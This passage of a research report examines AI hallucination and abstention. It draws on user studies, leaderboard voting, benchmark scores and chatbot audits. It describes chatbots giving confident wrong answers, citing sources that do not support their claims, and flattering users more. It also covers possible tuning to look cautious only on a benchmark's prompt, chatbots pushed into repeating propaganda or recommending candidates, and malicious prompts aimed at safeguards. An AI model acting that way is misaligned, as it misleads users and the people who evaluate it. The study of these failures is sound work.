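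Refusals had much less effect on ratings of the whole system. At the end of the session, participants rated the AI's competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and said whether they intended to use it in future. Their responses did not differ significantly between the groups, even when the AI had refused 22% of the questions. Only people with a strong dislike of uncertainty rated the refusing systems lower, by 0.41 points. This is some evidence against Wei Xing's prediction that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that often abstained, but it is a weak test, because participants used the AI for a single session of about 17 minutes and the questions were not their own.

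When there were two refusals, giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91. When there were four, the improvement was small and could have been due to chance.

Participants did not trust the AI's answers more when it sometimes refused to answer. Nahar and colleagues conclude that users don't automatically recognize caution as discernment. But in every group, half of the answers the AI gave were false. Its refusals had not made it more reliable, so participants were right not to trust it more. Users might trust a model more if it abstained on the questions it would have got wrong.

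A hedge gives users information they can act on, but they don't always use it well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 208 people in which the AI's certainty affected participants' confidence in their decisions more than the correctness of its advice did, though both effects were small. On a seven-point scale, participants were 0.25 points more confident when the AI was highly certain and 0.14 points more confident when its advice was correct.

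Earlier studies reviewed in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) had similar results. In one, hedging made people accept fewer answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In another, Rechkemmer and Yin found that the accuracy people observed in a model affected their acceptance of its answers more than its stated confidence did. This is more encouraging for truthful developers, because it shows that people respond to errors they can see.

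The form of the warning matters too. Some participants in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) used marks on individual uncertain words to decide what to check. Others ignored the warnings because they didn't know how the system calculated its certainty, or because they noticed that the certainty didn't match the quality of the answers. A developer therefore gains little from displaying confidence levels until they are well calibrated.

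### Leaderboards built on votes

Outside the laboratory, the largest record of what people prefer comes from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two anonymous models. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the visitor then votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only afterwards learns the models' names. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which takes account of the strength of each opponent. If one model leads another by d points, its expected share of the votes between them is

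1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of the time.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) used about 128,000 contests from 2024 and 2025 to estimate which features of an answer win these votes. A language model scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. Accuracy had the largest effect of any feature. All else equal, a user with average tastes picked an answer scored 7 over one scored 3 in 73% of cases, and almost never picked one scored 0.

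Small errors mattered much less. The same user picked a perfect answer over one scored 7 only 57% of the time, whereas an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time. By these estimates, a long answer with some errors would narrowly beat a shorter one with none. Tentative hedging reduced an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 47.5%. Voters may not notice small errors. The automatic scores are also imperfect, which probably makes accuracy look less important to voters than it is.

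Users may prefer answers that look well sourced, even when the citations don't support the claims. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes on models that search the web. Users preferred answers with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, the researchers checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. In their model of votes, the coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. If these correlations are causal, a developer could win almost as many votes by adding irrelevant citations as by adding supporting ones.

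Formatting has a similar influence. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes from a leaderboard run by the French government. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, so it would win about 53% of otherwise even contests. Adjusting the ranking for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

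Arena makes a narrower adjustment, for length, headings, lists and bold text. This has been the leaderboard's default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). It doesn't adjust for flattery or false confidence, so a model can still gain votes from either. Removing the effect of style also doesn't necessarily give a better measure of quality. A longer answer may be more complete, and Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that their adjusted ranking matched independent tests of capability better than the raw one.

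### Choosing which model to enter

Developers can also improve their scores by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. To show the effect of picking the best score, the team entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

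LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise, and that any developer could submit private versions. The point about noise is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes only its best score benefits from noise. With margins of about 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. That could raise a model several places where scores are close, though a true lead of 20 points would mean winning only 53% of votes.

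The gain is larger when the versions differ. Two versions of a bigger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A developer who chooses the higher-scoring version may be choosing one that voters like better, and Arena's operators defended this. They wrote in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". Whether this is positive depends on what voters reward. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on a test that resembles Arena from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks.

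Meta's Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, reached second place on the Arena leaderboard in April 2025, which puzzled users because it didn't seem that good. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released, according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they test is identical to the one they will release, and Arena removes models that don't match (Arena, 2026). The rule would still allow developers to release the version that users find most charming.

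### Users who do punish errors

Some voters care much more about accuracy than others. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users give it no weight, while a quarter give it at least 1.6 times as much weight as the average user does. Voters' preferences also depend on the purpose of the question. *SciArena* (2025) reports that voters on a leaderboard for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred citations that supported the text, and that length influenced them much less than it influenced the general public on Arena. Miroyan and colleagues likewise found that length mattered less than half as much when people wanted to look up a fact.

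These differences give a developer a reason to tailor its answers. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a service that knew each user's tastes and used them to choose among ten models' answers. They predicted that users would prefer its choice to the best single model's answer 65% of the time, even though the chosen models had lower benchmark scores on average. Such a service could send careful answers to people who value accuracy and pleasing ones to everyone else, so the people least likely to notice errors might receive the most of them.

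Votes on a free website are a poor guide to what business customers want. Fradkin and colleagues cite market research by Demirer and co-authors, who found that no single model dominates across uses. That fits with buyers choosing models for particular jobs, but it doesn't show that they leave a supplier because its models make things up. Researchers would need to follow customers after they discovered an error and compare them with similar customers who had not to show that.

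## Benchmarks: how often released models guess wrongly

Developers of similarly capable models have made very different choices about how readily their models guess, and some have changed those choices within months. The most useful record of these choices is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that subtracts points for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, launched it in November 2025.

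### How AA-Omniscience works

The first version of the benchmark in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then rewrote or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The company tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the questions were hard, so models make far more errors on this test than they would in ordinary use.

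Models answer without web search or other tools. The prompt tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong and that they should answer only if they are confident. Another language model grades each answer. For example, if a question asks for the heating value of coal coke and the correct answer is 24.8, "24.8" is graded as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and "I'm not certain" as not attempted. In both the net score and the hallucination rate, a partially correct answer counts the same as an abstention.

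In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it removed the 600 questions it had published, along with those that no longer distinguished between models because too many answered them correctly. It then corrected some of the remaining questions and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions are harder, so old and new scores are not comparable.

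### Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and net score (67) on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* when set to its highest effort level, which lets it reason longest before answering. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, at medium effort.

Fable's own hallucination rate can be calculated from its other two scores. If it answered 79% of the questions correctly and its net score is 67, it answered about 12% wrongly. It didn't get 21% of the questions right, so the rate is 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

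Carbon's accuracy at medium effort is between 45% and about 66%. The lower limit comes from *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026), which reports that no other model with an accuracy of at least 45% had so low a hallucination rate. The upper limit comes from Carbon's net score, which is at most 64 because Fable, at three effort levels, takes the top three places with 67, 65 and 64. The table gives the results per hundred questions, with Carbon's calculated from these limits.

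| | Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 45–66 |
| Wrong | 12 | about 2 |
| Abstained or partly right | 9 | 33–53 |
| Net score | 67 | 43–64 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |

Fable's hallucination rate is about 14 times Carbon's, but it gave only five to nine times as many wrong answers. Fable answers more questions correctly, so its rate is calculated over fewer questions and each error raises it more. A user deciding whether to trust an answer would care more about the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Leaving aside partial answers, that share is about 13% for Fable and between 2% and 5% for Carbon.

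Fable is the better choice for someone who can easily check answers, such as a novelist looking for period detail or a programmer who will run the code anyway. It gives them at least 13 more right answers per hundred questions. Carbon is better for a pharmacist, or a business whose software acts on answers that nobody reviews. With a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer, Fable would score −29 and Carbon at least 24. The two would score the same at a penalty between 1.3 and 3.5, depending on Carbon's exact accuracy.

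Carbon's abstentions would also be less of a drawback in a product with web search, since "I don't know" can trigger a search. Jackson and colleagues suggest using models with low hallucination rates this way even when they know relatively little. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that mostly avoids errors by not answering.

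How often a model guesses can also change with its settings. 虎嗅网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese news report on Carbon's launch, gives Carbon's hallucination rate as 11%, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the model Google had released shortly before. These launch figures were probably for high effort. Carbon at high effort is not among the three lowest rates on the current leaderboard, so its rate there must be at least about 8%. If the launch figures were for high effort, longer reasoning makes Carbon guess more often on questions it can't answer. Fable's accuracy rises by two points between high and maximum effort, while its error rate stays at 12–13%.

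### The record on the first version

When the test began, only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. The table shows four of those models. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
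| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude Opus 4.1 had slightly lower accuracy than GPT-5 but gave 18 fewer wrong answers per hundred. Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), attributes Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI (which makes Grok) mainly to accuracy.

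A developer's models might often guess wrongly because the developer lacks the skill to train them to abstain, or because it chooses not to. Lack of skill probably doesn't fully explain OpenAI's high rate. Its gpt-5-thinking-mini, from the same family as GPT-5, often abstained on SimpleQA, so the company had some method that worked.

The differences also appeared in Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiment. Without the consistency check or a stated scoring rule, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a wrong answer to about half of the questions it didn't get right. The share was 86% for GPT-5 and 97% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

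Google quickly reduced its models' hallucination rates. On AA-Omniscience, the rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, was 38 percentage points below that of Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI moved more slowly. In June 2026 its GPT-5.5 had the highest rate among leading models on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 86%, while GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had the lowest, at 28%. Google had released Argon by the end of September, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed the model's higher overall ranking partly to fewer hallucinations. In less than a year, Google had gone from releasing one of the models that guessed most often to releasing the two with the lowest hallucination rates.

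### Whether the new scoring changed the models

Kalai and colleagues argued that developers would train models to guess less if influential rankings penalized errors. Artificial Analysis began something close to a test of this in January 2026, when it added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index. The press often cites this index, a weighted average of several tests, when a major model comes out. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) mentions both Carbon's narrow lead over a rival and its low hallucination rate.

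Since September 2026, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has made up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate has made up another 5%. From June to September the weights were 8% and 4%. Suppose a model knows half the answers. If it abstains on the rest, it earns 5 index points for accuracy and 5 for not hallucinating, for a total of 10. If it guesses the rest and gets a tenth of them right, it earns 5.5 points for accuracy and none for not hallucinating. If accuracy made up the whole 15%, the model would earn 8.25 points by guessing and 7.5 by abstaining.

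These amounts are large enough to matter to a developer that wants to come first. Carbon ranked first in October with 59 points, one or two ahead of its nearest rivals. With a hallucination rate of 86% instead of 11%, it would have lost 3.75 points, and probably the lead, unless the extra guesses had produced many right answers.

The formula has a flaw, though. Suppose Fable learned the answers to one in a hundred of the test's questions that it now declines. Its accuracy would rise to 80%, which would add 0.10 points to its index score. But its hallucination rate would rise to 60%, because its 12 wrong answers would be a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly, and this would subtract 0.14 points. The model would know more and be no less truthful, yet its score would fall. Weighting the error rate instead of the hallucination rate would avoid this.

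The index also includes HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, at a weight of 10%. HLE-Diamond gives no credit for abstaining, so a developer does best by training a model to guess unless the prompt asks for caution.

The timing fits the idea that the index influenced Google. AA-Omniscience joined the index in January, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February with a much lower hallucination rate. *independent ai testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 48 on the revised index, three points behind GPT-5.2. At the June weights, cutting the hallucination rate by 38 percentage points raised a model's index score by about 1.5 points, half that gap.

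But the order of events doesn't show that the index caused the change. Google must have begun training Gemini 3.1 Pro well before its release, perhaps before the index changed, though the test had been public since November. Anthropic's models already guessed less when the test began, so Anthropic must have had other reasons for reducing guessing. GPT-5.5 still had a rate of 86% five months after the index changed, although OpenAI faced the same scoring as Google. Researchers were also publishing better methods for training models to abstain, and business customers may have been asking for fewer errors.

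Some developers may also have changed how their models take this test more than how they answer users. The test's prompt asks the model to be cautious, which chatbot users rarely do. A developer could raise its score by training the model to abstain after that kind of instruction, with little effect on ordinary users. Researchers could check by giving successive models the same questions without the instruction. To show that the index caused a change, they would need something like internal records of a developer choosing a more cautious version because of it.

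Other tests have begun to penalize errors too. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work on which a model gets no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other criterion. The index doesn't include this test, so comparing how fast errors fall on it and on AA-Omniscience might give some idea of how much inclusion in the index matters.

### Long conversations with citations

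The answer to each question in AA-Omniscience is a single name, date or number, but many users want a long explanation. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2025 in three-turn conversations. Each conversation began with one of 950 questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines or programming, and a language model playing the user then asked two follow-up questions. Except in programming, the tested model had to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge then looked for the source, opened the full text where it could, and checked whether the source supported the claim.

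The paper's "hallucination rate" is the share of checked claims whose cited source didn't exist or didn't support them. For programming, it is the share of responses that used a nonexistent package or function. A claim can be true even if its cited source doesn't support it, so these figures probably overstate how many statements were false.

Without web search, the average rate was 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 61.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude did only slightly better than Gemini, though it had a large advantage on short questions. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained much more often on short questions than in long answers. Training a model to decline short questions may therefore do little to stop it from making unsupported claims in an essay.

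Search cut Claude's average rate to 30.2% and GPT-5.2's to 38.2%. It mostly eliminated false references, but not citations of real sources that don't support the claim. The table shows how often each error occurred on the questions about research papers, without and with search.

| | Reference missing or wrong | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |
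| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |

Users are less likely to catch unsupported content when it comes with a link to a real paper, because the link looks convincing. Fan and colleagues point out that the models often couldn't open PDF files, so they may have relied on summaries instead of the full papers. Search didn't help in every field. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it.

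Depending on the model and subject, 3–20% of the incorrect references in a first answer also reappeared later in the conversation. The automated judge was fairly reliable, agreeing with human reviewers on 88% of decisions about content, while the two reviewers agreed with each other on 92.5%. That comparison covered only about 120 claims, all about research papers.

In the experiment with short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about real but obscure artworks and papers, and about others they had made up. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure paper leaves some trace in the training data, enough for a model to attempt an answer but too little to get it right.

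### Easy questions asked many times

A model may also know how to answer a question and still get it wrong on some attempts. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this for 18 models. They wrote 544 simple prompts in groups of four, and the prompts in each group set the same task with different details. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only groups in which at least three of four people had solved the original prompt and at least one older model had failed.

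The researchers ran each prompt six times and estimated how often a model would get a whole group of four prompts right, with four attempts at each.

| | Right on one attempt | Right on all 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

People got 90.8% of the original prompts right, so these models are at least as good as people on a single attempt. The models' mistakes cluster on particular prompts. If Astra's errors were random, it would have got all 16 attempts right only about 70% of the time. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check would miss many of these failures, because a model may give the same wrong answer each time.

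OpenAI's model comes first here, whereas Anthropic's has the best net score on AA-Omniscience and Google's the lowest hallucination rate. The tests measure different things. About 73% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam came from misreading a picture, which has little to do with guessing at facts. Another 8% came from errors closer to hallucination, in which the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one in the prompt, or accepted a false premise.

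Kelly and colleagues also looked at whether models signal doubt when they are wrong. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did the labelling. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon repeated it, the figures were 26%, 10% and 6%, so the order stayed the same. However, the researchers didn't label correct answers. If Anthropic's models hedge just as often when they are right, their hedges don't help users spot errors.

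### Which old faults have disappeared

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and counted a finding as expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026. By that standard, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger.

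Some older findings are now out of date, including those on invented references. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, fake references were rare, though some other models still produce them. This is consistent with HalluHard's much higher figures, because HalluHard tested older models and required a source for every detail. Hallucinations about niche subjects and invented names for software packages have become less common but still occur.

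Sycophancy has declined in some forms but increased in one. Models have largely stopped abandoning correct answers when a user challenges them. In all, six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception no longer hold. But models now match their praise to the user's preference more strongly than when researchers first reported the behavior.

Users can easily catch invented references and tend to enjoy praise, so developers' incentives could explain why models now rarely invent references but praise users more. Models may also invent fewer references because they have become more capable. Queen and Zou describe the expired findings as mostly failures of capability, and most of the persistent ones as matters of preference and judgment. Models also cave less often when challenged, which doesn't fit a simple account in which developers keep whatever users like, since many people enjoy winning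 an argument.

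## Audits: what consumer chatbots tell people

A consumer chatbot combines a model with web search, standing instructions and default settings, and any of these can change how often it answers and how often it is wrong. Auditors test the whole product by asking it questions and checking the replies. Audits are therefore closer than benchmarks to what users see, though auditors choose the questions and some choose very hard ones.

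### NewsGuard's false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests whether leading chatbots repeat false claims that are spreading online. Each round covers ten claims. NewsGuard writes three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025).

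NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their responses in August 2025, compared with 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, non-answers fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard calls this a "structural tradeoff". Chatbots used to decline some questions, citing the date their training data ended or the sensitivity of the subject. Once they could search the web, they answered every question, but sometimes relied on sites that propagandists had planted.

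This is the choice between guessing and abstaining, applied to the news. But the two headline figures leave out responses that debunked a claim, which also became more common.

| | Repeated the claim | Didn't answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The June and July rows, which cover 11 chatbots, come from NewsGuard's report for June (2025) and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The debunking figures in the two August rows are calculated from the other columns.

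Between the two Augusts, false responses rose by 17 percentage points and debunks by 14. If a debunk counts as a right answer, the net score (right minus false) barely changed, from 33 to 30. Users gained overall only if a false response harms them less than about 0.8 times as much as a debunk helps them. The harm is probably greater than that for someone deciding whether to believe a story about a war, so the change looks bad for users on these prompts. Web search and fewer refusals made the chatbots more useful and accurate on some other prompts, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

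NewsGuard (2025) announced in the accompanying press release that the average "fail rate" had doubled. But the fail rate in NewsGuard's monthly reports includes non-answers, and by that definition it fell from 49% to 35%.

The rise in false responses is also less certain than the fall in non-answers. The false share went from 20% to 35% between July and August 2025, and if the comparison had ended in July, the increase would have been only two percentage points. Each edition tests just ten claims, so the result depends heavily on which ones NewsGuard picks. Non-answers, by contrast, fell in every row of the table.

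AdNews' *AI false information rate nearly doubles* (2025) gives false-response rates of 10% for Anthropic's Claude, 17% for Google's Gemini, 47% for Perplexity and 57% for Inflection's Pi. Each rate is based on 30 responses, so the gap between Claude and Gemini is two false responses (three and five).

NewsGuard now publishes the audit quarterly. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots again in May, but its public summary gives no overall rate. None of these summaries includes a reply from the developers.

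### Ordinary news questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested chatbots on questions that audiences had asked. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put a common set of 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The broadcasters' journalists rated 2,709 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the chatbot had added a slant that was not in its source.

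The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the responses. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, at 31% of responses, and 20% had significant accuracy problems. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its responses, mostly because of its sourcing, while the other three chatbots ranged from 30% to 37%. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as fact and linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information.

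Refusals fell from 3% in the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, to 0.5% (17 of 3,113 questions) in the EBU study. The EBU interprets this as chatbots becoming more willing to answer, whether or not they can answer well. But the share of responses with significant problems also fell, from 51% to 37% in the BBC's own part of the study. Refusals had been too rare for the decline to affect quality much, and chatbots can usually find a reliable report on an ordinary news question. They may not find one on the claims NewsGuard tests, which it picks because they are false and spreading.

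The broadcasters have an interest in the result. They were judging how chatbots used their own journalism, and in the report they ask for more control over that use and for prominent links. They also began each question with a request such as "Use DW sources where possible". Few users would add this, and it gives a chatbot more chances to get its sourcing wrong. Reuters asked the four companies for comment, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

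The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. There appears to have been no new round by July 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the 2025 figures were still in use that month.

A newer test gives a more favourable picture. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put factual questions about fresh news to six models over 14 days and found 88.1% of 12,600 answers correct. Gemini 3 Flash made a mistake about once in 22 questions and GPT-5 about once in seven, whereas Gemini came last in the broadcasters' study. Google had released a new model in the meantime, but the measures also differ. A right answer with a bad link counts as accurate in the newer test and as a significant problem in the broadcasters' study. The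 paper warns that its test conditions were favourable, and that a chatbot that fails 5% of the time encourages more reliance than one that fails 30% of the time.

Most auditors ask each question once or a few times. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, spent ten weeks in 2026 asking leading models the same questions every day. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity's staff marked the answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

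Full Fact describes the results as mixed. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main piece of misinformation associated with the sensitive questions. But some models presented old rules or figures as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases a model was clearly inconsistent, which a user might not notice because they would have no reason to ask the same question again the next day.

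### Voting questions

A voter who gets an outdated deadline may lose the chance to vote. In October 2026 the consulting firm Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), tested ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity, and Google's Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews on voters' questions. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and Bot Mutiny summarized them in *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

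On voting logistics, 13.9% of answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. If each product received the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

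Anthropic replied that IFPG had done part of the research through Claude's developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. IFPG said it had compared Claude's answers there with those on the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Claude's poor result is surprising because it had the lowest rate of false claims in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit. A possible explanation is that training a model to abstain when its confidence is low does little about outdated facts, since it may have high confidence in a deadline that was correct at the last election.

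Earlier in the year, *AI and Elections* (2026), by the American nonprofit States United, reported much better results for ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries. In autumn 2025, States United found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, it found none in 402 responses, which mainly covered three states. But accurate answers often left out information voters needed. ChatGPT omitted candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, and only 39.4% of its responses mentioned the state's official election website.

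Around 2 February, during the second round, Google began replacing its written answers to election questions with lists of links. Before the change, 55.6% of its summaries had mentioned an official state site, and afterwards none of the responses did. A bare list of links can't misstate a deadline, so Google's perfect score partly reflects the switch away from written answers. When States United asked Google's AI why the change had happened, the response listed accuracy, fewer hallucinations and making search easier to monetize. That is weak evidence of Google's motives, since models can generate plausible but false explanations.

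### Google's AI Overviews

Unlike chatbots, which people choose to open, Google's AI Overviews appear above the search results whether or not anyone asks for them. For *The New York Times*, the start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on the SimpleQA questions and used its own language model to check the answers. The Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google switched to a newer Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

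Google said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't reflect what people search for. The second criticism is reasonable. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, so the error rate on ordinary searches could well be lower than 9%.

As accuracy rose, the answers became harder to check, because the linked pages didn't fully support 56% of the correct ones, up from 37%. States United calls these figures error rates, but they describe answers that were right. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found fewer unsupported statements when they ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April. Of the 98,020 claims in the Overviews, 4.1% conflicted with a cited page and another 7.0% did not appear in the text of the cited pages.

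Health questions produced worse results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested the Overviews in September 2026 on 3,611 health questions from a set for which physicians had written grading criteria, which GPT-4.1 applied. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy, but 89% of the lost points were for missing content, not false statements. On a general check, 93.4% of the Overviews contained no factual errors.

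That check missed many inaccurate or potentially harmful claims. For 2,065 of the Overviews, the physicians had named a specific claim of this kind to avoid, such as advice to test a patient's blood every two weeks when the drug can become toxic within days. Of these Overviews, 22.2% made at least one such claim. The questions were longer than typical searches, so the figure doesn't apply to all health searches on Google. Overviews were also more likely to cite no sources for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

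### Why the rates can't be compared

These audits give failure rates of 45%, 35%, 22%, 14% and 9%, but these figures are not a sound basis for ranking the products or identifying a trend. The prompts alone can make a large difference. For a test that Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, NewsGuard staff wrote 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda. One was "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", about an attack that Russia had carried out. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that six chatbots failed to challenge the false story in only 12 of 180 responses, or 7%. NewsGuard's own audits also include malicious prompts, which may explain part of their higher failure rates.

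Developers often object to tests that push a chatbot towards failure. Before the midterms, NPR asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for. All declined at first, but four produced lists after two or three prompts, often once the user claimed to be in a hurry. OpenAI replied that the experiment was "not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT". That is a fair objection if the test is used to estimate how often users get bad answers, but a voter who really is in a hurry could still get one in the same way.

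Results also vary by language and product. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), a NewsGuard audit in seven languages, found that more than half of the responses in Russian and in Chinese either repeated a false claim or gave no answer. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) asked voice assistants to read out falsehoods. ChatGPT Voice complied 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ always declined.

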